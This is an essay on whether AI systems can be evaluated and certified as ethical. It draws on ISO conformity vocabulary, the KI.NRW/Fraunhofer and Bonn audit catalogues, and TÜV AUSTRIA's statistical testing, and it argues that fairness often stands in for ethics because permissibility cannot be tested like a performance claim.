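# Evaluating and certifying the ethics of AI systems, and why fairness often stands in for it

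## What a certificate needs, and what "ethics" can refer to

Certification is a formal statement, usually by an independent body, that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated criteria. Appliances are certified for energy efficiency, factories for quality management, and engineers for their training. Governments, standards bodies and testing companies have been building similar schemes for artificial intelligence for several years. Most of these schemes test reliability, security, privacy and fairness between groups of people. Several also include "ethics" in their name or aims, but few result in a judgement on whether a system is ethically acceptable.

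This raises the questions of whether anyone could reach such a verdict through evaluation and certification, and why schemes that promise ethics so often assess fairness.

### Who does what

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), an international standard, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. One way to do this is an audit, in which someone gathers information and evaluates it objectively to find out how far the requirements are met. An audit may lead to a certificate or only to a report. In this standard's vocabulary, certification is a statement by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. When a supplier vouches for its own product, the correct word is "declaration". Many people still call this "self-certification", including Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp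 and colleagues (2021) in *AI Certification*, a survey of early schemes, so it is worth checking who signed an AI label.

Certification involves three kinds of organisation. A standard setter, such as ISO, writes the requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself, and its *Conformity assessment* page refers anyone who wants one to an outside certification body. This assessor compares the product or organisation with the requirements. An accreditation body checks that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent.

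Accreditation for AI certification is still limited. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, is still developing accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) noted that people can already obtain certificates of competence in checking AI systems, though none from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and judged the market too immature for accreditation to deliver its full benefits. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a consortium set up that June has a year to write, among other things, a voluntary code of ethics for the people who check AI systems.

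### What a criterion has to contain

Toy safety testing is a simple example of how certification works. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) bans products for children under three that have dangerously small parts. Testers check parts with a cylinder about the size of a small child's fully expanded throat. According to CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling*, a part is too small if it fits entirely inside the cylinder, in any orientation and without squeezing. Pieces that break off count too, so the tester first treats the toy as roughly as a child would. The manufacturer or importer then issues a Children's Product Certificate, which is strictly speaking a declaration.

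A criterion must meet five requirements before an assessor can certify it. The cylinder test meets all five, but a criterion such as "the tool treats people with respect", applied to software that ranks job applicants, does not clearly meet any of them.

| What the criterion needs | Small parts in toys | "The hiring tool treats applicants with respect" |
|---|---|---|
| A defined object | One model of toy, and whatever breaks off it | The software, or the software as one employer uses it? |
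| A requirement | No part may fit inside the cylinder | Someone must first spell out "respect" |
| Admissible evidence | The result of the fitting, after rough handling | Perhaps test rankings, complaints, interviews |
| A threshold | Entirely inside, or not | None obvious |
| Agreement between competent assessors | Close to certain | Doubtful |

Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, requirements don't have to be numerical. They can be "detailed or general", and the definition of inspection lets an inspector use professional judgement to decide whether something conforms to general requirements. Ethics is therefore not excluded merely because it can't be measured.

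Agreement between assessors is more necessary, because a certificate is of little use if the next assessor would have refused it. A draft of ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2025) lists comparability of results among its five principles, and allows a standard to include test methods where "repeatable and reproducible results" depend on them. The UK government raised a related concern that certifying the methods of AI assessors may suggest a consensus that does not exist, because best practice is still emerging.

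These conditions already shape what AI certificates are likely to cover. ISO and IEC are preparing a guide for anyone who wants to set up a certification scheme for AI systems, and a working draft of it, *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), contains a list of 25 properties that a scheme might assess. "Bias and fairness" is on the list. Ethics is not. The list is open-ended, so its drafters have not ruled ethics out, and it does have room for words as loose as "suitability" and "trustworthiness". But a note to the drafters warns that a property is unlikely to stay if nobody can state it as a specified requirement, because assessment would then be impossible. The same draft asks the scheme's owner or the applicant to identify the system's intended purpose. It contains no step at which an assessor judges whether the purpose is a good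 one. (The guide was still a draft in August 2026, and the wording may have changed since 2024.)

Even the first condition for a certificate, a defined object to assess, is unsettled for AI. BSI, the British standards body, has a proposal for a further standard on how to describe an AI system for assessment, including where its boundaries lie, because the guide leaves that open.

### Why certificates exist, and two ways they fail

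A hospital that buys a hiring tool sees a ranked list of names, but not the training data or whether the maker tested anything. Cihon and colleagues explain certification as a remedy for this gap between what makers know and what buyers can find out, and they borrow two terms from the management literature. *Credence attributes* show up only as trends over many observations. Bias is an example, because an applicant cannot detect it from a single rejection, but someone with data on ten thousand rejections might. *Potemkin attributes* cannot be observed from outside at all, because they concern how a system was made, such as whether the maker followed its own ethical standards during development. An assessor can collect the data needed to check credence attributes and ask for inside access to check Potemkin attributes.

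Certification is also meant to change behaviour, since makers get credit for meeting the criteria and risk exposure if they don't. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified firms were more likely to have environmental practices and that firms with such practices performed better. These findings are some evidence that certification affects behaviour, but they are correlations, and greener firms may be more likely to apply.

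The same paper distinguishes two ways certification can fail. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, an object receives a certificate without meeting the criteria, or meets them and is refused one. "Ethics washing", where a company proclaims principles that it does not enforce, is an example. In *means-ends decoupling*, the object meets every criterion, but this does not achieve the scheme's purpose. Cihon and colleagues saw this risk in a European Commission plan to certify AI systems against the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, if the criteria left out part of what "trustworthy" means in those guidelines.

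Both failures turn up in toys. Neofotistos, Cowles and Sharma (2017), in *Choking Hazards*, reviewed 303 products recalled in the US between 2003 and 2014 because of small parts. For about 83 per cent of them, the product or piece was smaller than the cylinder. The manufacturers had tested these products and concluded that they were large and sturdy enough, so the assurance was wrong. The other 17 per cent were larger than the cylinder and posed a choking hazard all the same. There the test gave the answer it was designed to give, and the answer did not protect the child. Three of the four deaths in the data involved objects of this kind. (One of the authors works for Kids In Danger, an advocacy group that wants a larger cylinder, and a sample made up of recalls cannot show how often a toy that passes goes on to choke anyone.)

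An imperfect test may still be worth having. In 1990 CPSC knew of six deaths from items that had passed the cylinder test, but it kept the test. Four of the six deaths involved one type of toy, small human figures, and the Commission told its staff to look for a separate remedy for those and similar shapes. Wayne State University's *Data study from Wayne State answers whether federal regulations on toys prevent childhood choking deaths* (2019) reports 719 deaths of children and teenagers from choking on objects in 1968, the year before the US passed its toy safety act, and 184 in 2017. Much else changed in those five decades, so the whole fall can't be credited to toy rules, but the figures are consistent with the test doing some good.

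The two failures need different remedies. To prevent false certificates, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by qualified outsiders who gather their own evidence, with real consequences for failing. They rated self-certification of AI systems as poor protection against false certificates because of the conflict of interest. But better auditing can't fix a scheme with the wrong criteria. Someone has to decide what the scheme is for, and Cihon and colleagues call the choice of which problems it should address "ultimately a question of ethics".

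### Four things "the ethics of an AI system" can mean

*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) describes certification as an official statement that an AI system follows ethical principles and safety protocols and meets performance benchmarks. An assessor certifying a hiring tool would have to ask what is supposed to be ethical, and there are at least four possible answers.

One thing "ethics" can refer to is the system's purpose. Suppose an employer orders a tool that ranks applicants by how unlikely they are to join a trade union. A good engineer could make it accurate, secure and equally accurate for men and women, but each improvement would make things worse, because the objection is to ranking applicants this way at all. The permissibility question is whether anyone should build or use a system for its purpose, however well it works. Real cases are usually less extreme. Some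 people think no software should reject an applicant before a human has read the application, while others doubt that this is worse than leaving the decision to a tired recruiter with four hundred CVs to read.

"Ethics" can also refer to the system's properties and effects. Few would object to the purpose of a tool that helps a hospital find qualified nurses. But the tool might mark down anyone with a career gap, which would disadvantage women who stopped work to raise children, and it might give rejected applicants no reason they could contest. Tests of bias, privacy, security and explainability all belong in this category.

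"Ethics" can also refer to the conduct of the maker. The company might have consulted nurses, written down its reasoning, put the design before an ethics committee and fixed what the committee found. Checking these steps is a process assessment, which examines how an organisation handled ethical questions but not the resulting system. A conscientious company can still ship the tool that marks down mothers, and a careless one can build a good tool by luck. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a paper on software that reads emotions from faces, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management, so a certificate against it does not establish that any particular system complies with the EU's AI Act.

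Finally, the phrase can refer to the system's own judgement and conduct. This would have sounded odd when hiring software was a formula that added up points, but a tool built on a language model takes instructions in plain English. If a recruiter asks it to leave out everyone with a foreign-sounding name, it may refuse, object, or comply without comment. A tool that refuses might still produce skewed rankings in ordinary use, while the old formula, which had no moral judgement, might produce rankings that nobody minds. Cihon and colleagues mention in passing that future programmes might certify the ethics of an AI system or of its developers. In discussing certificates for individual people, they also write that moral character "is not readily testable".

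An assessor would need different evidence for each of the four. They can test the software for its properties, at least in part, and check records of the maker's conduct. The system's judgement shows in its responses to difficult requests. The purpose depends on the plan and setting in which the software is used, since one employer could use it to find nurses and another could use the same software to find union sympathisers.

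### Measuring what nobody can see

Suppose the assessor settles on the second meaning and wants to know whether the hiring tool is fair. Fairness cannot be measured directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies a set of ideas from the social sciences to this problem. A *construct* is something we care about but cannot observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status. To *operationalise* a construct is to tie it to something we can observe. The simplest way is to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes the construct's place, as income might for socioeconomic status. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the measurement captures the construct it is said to measure.

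Every step involves assumptions, and people get hurt when the assumptions are wrong. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Monthly wages were a reasonable proxy, but the system measured them badly. With COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, the problem is the proxy. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and arrests depend on where the police are looking as well as on who commits crimes.

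Hiring tools have the same problem, because "a good employee" is a construct too. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) discusses a tool that uses past salary to measure employee quality. Women and ethnic minorities who were paid less for the same work then rank as worse employees. The tool's arithmetic is correct, and it would return the same scores every time. Agreement between assessors therefore doesn't guarantee validity, since two assessors can get identical results from the same bad proxy.

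An auditor checking such a tool also needs a proxy. A common choice is a group fairness metric, which compares outcomes or errors between groups such as men and women. Whether that metric captures fairness depends on how one defines fairness, which Jacobs and Wallach call an *essentially contested* construct because it has several meanings that vary with context and sometimes conflict. One auditor may hold that a fair hiring tool shortlists men and women at the same rate, while another may hold that it gives equally qualified people the same chance, even if the overall rates differ. They could use the same data, agree on every calculation and still reach different verdicts. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values and that people should debate them openly in those terms, because the applicants whose jobs are at stake have little chance of taking part once the dispute is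 expressed in mathematics.

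## The German KI.NRW project: from an ethics requirement to six audit areas

In 2019 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia was working on a certificate for AI applications that was meant from the start to cover ethics. KI.NRW, the state's platform for AI, brought together computer scientists from Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute near Bonn, philosophers from the University of Bonn and lawyers from the University of Cologne. The project's opening white paper, *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Cremers, Englander et al., 2019), said the certificate should confirm a quality standard for applications that are "lawful and ethically acceptable". Accredited inspectors would check for responsible use as well as technical reliability.

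An audit catalogue followed, and later a separate catalogue of ethical requirements, so readers can trace what happened to the ethics part over five years.

### Ethics on top, six audit areas below

A diagram in the white paper puts "ethics and law" at the top, with the question of whether the application respects social values and laws. The six audit areas below it are autonomy and control, fairness, transparency, reliability, security, and data protection. "Autonomy" here mostly means the autonomy of the people who use the application or are affected by it.

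Cremers and colleagues defined the six areas so that, as far as possible, different specialists could evaluate each one separately. A data protection lawyer, for example, can study consent forms and deletion periods without knowing how to attack a neural network. The team derived the requirements in each area from existing principles of ethics and law. Fairness, for instance, comes from the general principle of equal treatment. They also had a method in mind for assessing fairness, which was to name the groups that might suffer discrimination, choose a definition of fairness and express it as a number. They offered no comparable method for assessing ethics as a whole.

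Dividing the work among specialists makes it more likely that two assessors will agree, which a certificate requires. But some questions fall outside every specialist's area. The white paper discusses the authorities' test of facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station, which produced too many errors. Cremers and colleagues thought that time and money would fix the errors, and that someone might one day combine face recognition with software that guesses people's intentions, and sound an alarm when a traveller behaves suspiciously. They asked how such surveillance would fit with the law "even if functioning optimally", and wrote that society has to make fundamental decisions about which applications to permit.

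Several of the six areas apply to such a system, especially data protection. An assessor could check how long the station keeps the images, who can see them and whether the software makes more mistakes with dark-skinned travellers. Even if the system did well on all these checks, it would still be an open question whether anyone should be watching travellers for signs of bad intent.

### Why ethics does not fit into a code

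In the philosophical part of the white paper, Cremers and colleagues warn against two misunderstandings. The first is about the project's scope. It dealt with specific applications for set tasks, so it left aside whether machines could ever be moral agents or have rights. The second is the hope that ethics can be written down as a code that answers yes or no to every question. They argue that this can't work because people disagree about which moral system is correct, and because ethics changes as people's historical experience shapes it and new technology creates problems nobody had before. In their view, philosophy can instead contribute new guidelines for the use of AI, with human rights as the framework.

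These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could program a complete moral system into a machine, which is the idea the authors were directly disputing, but weaker reasons to doubt that a person can reach a verdict on a particular case. Law changes too, and judges disagree about what law ultimately is, but courts still convict or acquit. A certificate also requires a yes or no, and the authors wanted inspectors to issue one. Their argument implies that inspectors need judgement and that a verdict may expire. Cremers and colleagues accepted the point about expiry and planned the audit catalogue as a "living document" that experts in technology, law and philosophy would keep updating.

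### A question to settle before the audit

Cremers and colleagues also wrote in the white paper that someone must clarify, as early as the design phase, whether the application is ethically and legally permissible and, if so, what limits apply to its design. One necessary condition, they wrote, is that everyone involved must keep their rights and freedoms and the same opportunities to make moral decisions that they would have without AI. For example, a recruiter who could give an unusual candidate a chance before the company bought a ranking tool should still be free to do so afterward.

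This order makes sense because high marks in an audit don't help if the system's purpose is wrong, as with the union-avoidance tool in the previous section. Dropping a plan is also much cheaper than dropping a finished product.

Settling permissibility in the design phase is difficult in practice, because inspectors usually arrive only once there is software to test. Either someone else would have to decide whether the system is permissible, or the inspector would have to reopen a decision on which the client has already spent a lot of money. The white paper treats permissibility as a joint task for philosophy, law and technology, and as a topic for public debate, but it doesn't name a body that would decide individual cases.

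Once an application has passed this step, the requirements of the six areas can still conflict. A bank's customers may want to know how its credit model works, while the bank wants to protect a trade secret. Cremers and colleagues address such conflicts with proportionality, a principle of constitutional law under which a restriction on someone's rights must not go further than its purpose justifies. Roughly, this means that an application like the credit model, which affects other people's rights, must generally be traceable. It may stay opaque in exceptional cases if that is proportionate after considering all the interests.

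Under proportionality, an assessor identifies the interests, asks how badly each would suffer, and looks for a balance, but without fixed weights for those interests. Cremers and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can weigh them in general, ahead of the individual case, so two conscientious assessors could follow the same steps and still disagree.

### How the assessment catalogue works

Fraunhofer IAIS published the audit catalogue in German in July 2021. The English translation, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), is about 160 pages long. It keeps the six areas almost unchanged as "dimensions of trustworthiness", widening "security" to "safety and security", but drops the heading "ethics and law". The list of authors no longer includes philosophers or lawyers; everyone on it works at Fraunhofer IAIS or in Bonn's computer science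 department. The guideline refers readers to the white paper for a full discussion of the dimensions.

To use the catalogue, the maker of a hiring tool would first write an *AI profile*, a short description of what the tool does, what data go in and come out, where people will use it and what part humans play in its operation.

The next step is the *protection requirements analysis*, in which the maker rates the damage that a malfunction or a breach of requirements could do in each dimension as low, medium or high. A dimension rated low needs no further assessment. For example, the maker of software that predicts machine failures in a factory can skip fairness, but the maker of a hiring tool cannot, because the tool makes or prepares decisions about people. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low, because an application whose errors did not matter could be replaced with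 a generator of random outputs.

The maker then goes through the *risk areas* of each remaining dimension. There are 19 in total, from two for fairness to five for reliability. Under fairness, the maker lists the groups that the tool might disadvantage, starting with those in Germany's equal treatment act. It describes what fairness means for this tool and which kinds of unequal treatment are justified. It picks a metric from an appendix of recognised definitions, or justifies using another, and sets a target range for the result. Poretschkin and colleagues set no thresholds themselves, because a number that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another.

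Once the general values have been broken down into specific criteria, the assessment works back up from the criteria to a judgment of each dimension. The maker documents what it has done with the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the tool's daily operation to meet the criteria. An assessor can check whether this documentation is plausible and complete or, for greater assurance, run their own tests. The remaining risks in each dimension then count as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

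In the last step, the assessor considers the risks across all dimensions together. If any risk is unacceptable, the assessor must not call the application trustworthy. If all remaining risks are negligible, the assessor is to call it trustworthy. Otherwise, the decision depends on whether the maker can show that the remaining risks are more or less unavoidable because reducing them would increase the risks in another dimension. For example, a bank might choose a credit model that its experts can interpret over an opaque one that predicts better, and defend the lower accuracy on those grounds. This step is a more orderly version of the white paper's weighing of interests, with written reasons.

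### Where the permissibility question went

None of the 19 risk areas covers whether anyone should build or use the application, though parts of that question come up elsewhere. The maker has to state in the AI profile in which settings nobody should use the application, but the profile only gives the assessor an overview. The fairness chapter goes further by requiring the maker to say which unequal treatment it considers justified and to show that it is lawful. An employer who wants to rank applicants by how unlikely they are to join a union would have to defend that in writing, and the German constitution protects the right to join one. The catalogue can therefore stop a bad purpose when that purpose is itself a form of discrimination.

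It is less useful for objections of another kind. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of an application that changes the voices of care staff so that patients with dementia believe they are talking to a relative. It has a high protection requirement under autonomy and control, so it gets closer scrutiny in that dimension's two risk areas, which are the division of tasks between humans and the application, and the information that users and affected people receive. People will disagree about whether this deception is kind or degrading. An assessor who objects to it could perhaps record an unacceptable remaining risk to the patients' autonomy, which would block a positive verdict under the rules. But neither risk area directly covers whether the deception is acceptable, and an assessor who looks only at task division and information may never consider it.

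The catalogue's definition of risk explains much of this. Its ratings start from a malfunction or a breach of requirements, while the worry about Südkreuz was surveillance that works. Under safety and security, Poretschkin and colleagues leave out dangers that exist even when the application makes no errors, on the grounds that these are not specific to AI. They also set aside two broader worries, that people may lose skills when software takes over part of their job and that it may become impossible to say which human is responsible for a decision. They write that such issues are "at a higher level than this AI assessment catalog".

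Leaving the permissibility of a system's purpose out of the audit can be reasonably defended. Poretschkin and colleagues wanted to cover the risks that machine learning adds, and objections to a purpose are often much older than machine learning. A testing company also has no mandate to decide what a society permits, and a client refused by one company can go to another. A laboratory that tests toys with a small-parts cylinder doesn't decide whether toy guns are good for children, and few people would want it to. On this view, parliaments should decide what is permissible, and the EU's draft AI Act, which the authors discuss, already listed prohibited applications.

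I find the defence convincing as an account of what a testing company should do.

However, if the audit does not judge an application's purpose, a pass no longer supports the claim that the application is "ethically acceptable", which is what the white paper promised. Many readers will miss this difference because they will take the word "trustworthy" to include a judgement on the purpose.

### The emotion recognition trial

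In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to use the catalogue to certify the software behind RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. The software's purpose is open to dispute. A visitor stands before a screen that shows a dangerous riot. At intervals a webcam captures the visitor's face, a small neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

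The object of the assessment was the part of the installation that receives the webcam images and returns an emotion. The team began with the protection requirements:

| Dimension | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Medium | Processes faces, but with limited impact on people's rights |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | Influences visitors' perception while the film lasts |
| Transparency | Low | Opacity has little effect on safety or usefulness |
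| Reliability | Medium | Errors spoil the experience but cause no major harm |
| Safety and security | Low | No risk of injury or large financial loss |
| Data protection | Medium | Uses live images of faces, which the team did not consider particularly sensitive |

These ratings are judgements, and another assessor might well have given live images of faces a higher rating. Four dimensions needed a closer look, and Autischer and colleagues chose two of them, reliability and fairness, to keep the exercise manageable.

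On reliability, they found that the system performed well enough within its defined scope but lacked complete documentation and tests of its robustness. They considered it certifiable with better testing and documentation. On fairness, they found no clear metrics, no defined groups and too little analysis of possible bias, and concluded that the system was not certifiable without significant further work. The available material contained too little evidence to tell whether the software treats anyone unfairly.

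The trial has other limits, most of which the team acknowledge. The developers had built the software years earlier for an artwork, with no thought of certification, and were no longer working on it. The lead developer answered questions, but nobody could fill the gaps or fix the faults, as a company seeking a certificate would. Autischer and colleagues did not know exactly which model the installation used, so they assumed it was the standard one from EmoPy, an open-source toolkit, and they assumed the four emotions as well. The trial is therefore better evidence about the catalogue than about the film. The team found the catalogue thorough and well structured, but slow to work through, with near-duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer them. They also noted that it relies on documentation and never requires assessors to inspect the code.

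Whether software should read emotions from faces at all did not come up, and none of the six dimensions would have raised it. There is a problem of construct validity here too. The developers trained and tested the network on photographs that carried emotion labels, so good performance means that its answers match the labels. A visitor can look frightened without being frightened, and a match with the labels cannot reveal the difference. (The statistical testing of performance is a subject of its own.)

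In a gallery this may not matter much, because visitors choose to stand in front of the camera and the worst outcome is a strange film. Suppose an employer used the same network to judge applicants during video interviews. The fairness rating would presumably rise to high, and the assessor would want much better evidence that the software works equally well for everyone. If the employer supplied that evidence and did as well in the other dimensions, the rules would lead to a positive verdict. Many people would still think no employer should screen applicants by facial expression, and EU law now bans some uses of emotion recognition.

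### Context dependence, and the Bonn catalogue

The gallery and the job interview illustrate the project's main obstacle, which is that whether a system is acceptable depends on who uses it, for what, and on whom. Sometimes a change of setting affects only the pass mark. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends a BLEU score of at least 35 for machine translations of social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. With emotion recognition, a change of setting can also create an objection that did not exist before.

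This makes certification difficult because a certificate should mean the same thing whoever holds it. Poretschkin and colleagues made their catalogue usable for almost any application by letting each maker propose and defend its own criteria. But two hiring tools could then pass after meeting different definitions of fairness, and a buyer would have to read the documentation to find out which. The context can also change after the assessment. If a new law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums, software that does so is no longer fair, even if it was when it was assessed. The catalogue therefore requires makers to assign people to watch for such changes.

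The project returned to explicitly ethical requirements in 2024 with *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024), written for "Zertifizierte KI" (Certified AI), the flagship project that KI.NRW had set up to continue the work. Corrêa and Mönig are based at the University of Bonn's Center for Science and Thought, whose work spans philosophy and the natural sciences. Their six principles are fairness, privacy and data protection, safety and robustness, sustainability, transparency and explainability, and truthfulness. Sustainability and truthfulness were not on the Fraunhofer list. The catalog again has a level above the six, now made up of four overarching principles: autonomy, which was on the Fraunhofer list, beneficence, the avoidance of harm, and accountability.

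Corrêa and Mönig write that in ethics "easy yes-or-no answers do not exist". They note that most dilemmas depend heavily on context, that the context changes over time, and that moral values are abstract. They conclude that minimum requirements are hard to formulate and should vary with the field of application, the level of risk and the people affected. They still propose some minimum requirements, which they argue are general enough for many different contexts.

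Under fairness, for instance, developers should analyse their system for bias, disclose what they find, reduce the bias and, in high-risk uses, have humans review the results. Corrêa and Mönig give the example of a credit system that gives good scores to 85 per cent of a majority group and 50 per cent of a minority, which might indicate unfairness. An assessor could check whether the developers had taken these four steps, but the requirements set no pass mark. If the developers raised the minority's figure to 70 per cent and disclosed the remaining gap, two assessors could still disagree about whether that was enough.

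Corrêa and Mönig also bring back the question of whether a system is permissible, now as a risk level. For each principle, they sort systems into the four levels of the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable, and their only requirement for an unacceptable system is to terminate it. The Fraunhofer catalogue had dropped the possibility that the right answer is to stop. It is less clear how an assessor would know that a system is unacceptable. Under fairness, a system is unacceptable if it uses sensitive information, or stand-ins for it, in applications that "can violate fundamental human rights and values", but almost any hiring tool can do that if someone builds or uses it badly.

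Their examples also leave the matter unsettled. Under safety and robustness, they list software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend as unacceptable. Under fairness, they treat the same kind of software as a high-risk use that needs a human moderator. The two passages are compatible because the levels apply to each principle separately, but a system that must be shut down on safety grounds doesn't need a moderator to keep it fair.

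A more promising reply to context dependence is to set minimum requirements separately for each field of use. In 2019, Cremers and colleagues announced plans to do this through special catalogues for certain application areas and risk classes. Likewise, the small-parts cylinder covers only products for small children, so its size doesn't also have to suit furniture and machine tools. A catalogue for hiring tools could name the groups to compare, prescribe one metric and set a pass mark, so that any two certificates issued under it would mean the same thing.

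Someone would still have to choose the metric and the pass mark, and that choice involves values as well as statistics. A catalogue for a specific field can also presuppose that a use is permissible. A pass mark for emotion recognition in job interviews, for example, assumes that employers may use it there. But permissibility is also easier to decide within a narrow field. The question of whether an employer may use such software to reject applicants is specific enough for a yes or a no, even though there is probably no general answer to whether software may ever read emotions from faces. The hiring catalogue could give that answer on its first page, before any of the tests.

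## TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue: an ethics pillar beside statistical tests

TÜV AUSTRIA, an Austrian testing and inspection company, made ethics a named part of its Trusted AI scheme, alongside some demanding statistical tests. The Fraunhofer catalogue, by contrast, has no heading for ethics.

The scheme grew out of work that began in 2019 with machine learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) proposed audits of secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. The first version was limited to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. Industry wanted certificates for such uses, and these problems are defined clearly enough to derive test rules from them.

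Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, sort TÜV AUSTRIA's current catalogue into three pillars: Secure Software Development, Functional Requirements, and Ethics & Data Privacy. Companies can already buy the certificate, but it isn't part of an accredited scheme. Schweighofer and colleagues use "certification" to mean a statement that a system meets the catalogue's own requirements.

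They call the functional requirements the core of the scheme. These requirements make it easier to see what a comparable test of ethics would need.

### Functional trustworthiness

A claim that software is "80 per cent accurate" means little until the maker says what it is accurate on. The scheme uses the term *functional trustworthiness* for a performance claim that an outsider could check. Such a claim requires a statistical definition of the domain in which people will use the system, minimum performance requirements that reflect the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

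The domain definition describes the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a procedure for drawing samples. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of software that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. The maker would have to state which machine produces the parts, which sizes and colours are acceptable, what resolution the photographs need, and how to pick the parts for the test.

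Suppose 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red. One tester picks parts at random from production, while another picks equal numbers of each colour. Here is how three imaginary scratch detectors would score on average:

| Detector | Blue parts right | Red parts right | Score, random sample | Score, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 60% | 92% | 80% |
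| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Detector A is useless on red parts, yet it gets the same score as detector C on a random sample. If the sample has equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80 per cent guarantees that the detector gets at least 60 per cent of the red parts right. Neither sampling method is wrong, and Schweighofer and colleagues point out that a factory may not want to give red parts much weight if they are very rare.

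That is a commercial decision for metal parts. But if the software ranks job applicants and the "red parts" are applicants with a disability, the same decision determines how much their rejections count in the final score. The sampling plan can therefore contain an ethical choice made before anyone applies the ethics chapter.

The samples must also be independent of the data used to build the model. Schweighofer and colleagues describe an early version of a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers had 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and the validation data. The model could score well by recognising features of individual patients. A later version accounted for this overlap in the split and performed worse.

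The minimum performance requirements come from the business case, the law and a risk analysis. They can cover discrimination and resistance to attack as well as accuracy. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, how certain the test must be depends on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. That makes sense when a factory checks for scratches, because the factory pays for the mistakes, but it makes less sense for a hiring tool, because the applicants bear much of the risk.

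### How many cases are enough

Suppose the requirement is 99 per cent accuracy, and the maker wants to show at 95 per cent confidence that the system reaches it. The tester starts by assuming that the system is no better than the requirement, and then asks how likely a perfect result would be. A system that is right exactly 99 per cent of the time has a probability of 0.99 of getting one random case right, 0.99 × 0.99 of getting two right, and 0.99ⁿ of getting *n* right in a row. The tester needs this probability to fall to 5 per cent or less:

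0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The system therefore has to get all 299 independent cases right. Allowing one error raises the required sample to 473 cases, and allowing two raises it to 628. The tester must fix the sample size and the number of allowed errors in advance, because a maker who could keep adding cases until the system passed would have a good chance of getting a bad system through.

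Good systems can also fail the test. A system that is right 99.5 per cent of the time makes half the permitted errors, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake, so its maker would be wise to pay for a larger sample.

Schweighofer and colleagues work through a milder example, in which a system must be 90 per cent accurate and gets 94 per cent of the test cases right. With 100 cases it does not pass, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would do at least as well about 12 per cent of the time. With 200 cases that probability drops to about 3 per cent, and the system passes.

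Setting a separate requirement for each group means testing more parts. If the scratch detector must reach 99 per cent on red parts alone, the tester needs 299 red parts and must go through roughly 1,500 parts from ordinary production to find them. Schweighofer and colleagues also require a correction when several tests use the same data, since each test adds a chance of a false pass. The simplest correction they describe divides the permitted 5 per cent by the number of tests, so for two colours the tester would need 368 parts of each.

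A hiring tool that passes by making no errors in 299 test cases could still have an error rate just under 1 per cent, which would mean almost 500 mistakes in 50,000 applications. But the buyer knows what the maker has shown and how to repeat the test.

### The same test for "ethically justifiable"

Schweighofer and colleagues open their summary of the ethics pillar by saying that the first thing to ask is whether realising a particular system is "ethically justifiable in the first place".

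A test for a hiring tool that rejects applicants before any human has read their applications might require that the tool's use be ethically justifiable in at least 99 per cent of cases, at 95 per cent confidence.

It isn't clear what the tester should draw 299 of. A sample of individual rejections can't show whether automatic rejection is acceptable, because the objection is to the practice itself and applies equally to every case. The 299 cases are closer to one observation repeated than to 299 independent ones. Sampling different hiring tools would give a result about hiring tools in general, but the client wants a certificate for this one.

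Each case would also need a correct answer to compare with. When two inspectors disagree about a faint scratch, they can use a magnifying glass. Two people who disagree about automatic rejection may already know every relevant fact about the tool, so a closer look won't help them. A panel could vote, but the label would then record what the panel thinks. (Disputes over moral labels also trouble tests of a model's own moral judgement.)

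Someone also has to decide what counts as an error and how serious it is. A scratch detector can miss a scratch or raise a false alarm, and the factory can work out what each mistake costs. But averaging is a poor way to combine ethical failings, because rejecting one applicant for her religion may be worse than sending a hundred others a curt email.

Setting an acceptable error rate is also a problem. Factories accept that one part in a hundred gets the wrong label, but people find some wrongs unacceptable at any rate, and no finite sample can show that something never happens.

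So the statistical test lacks a population, agreed labels, an error measure and a threshold.

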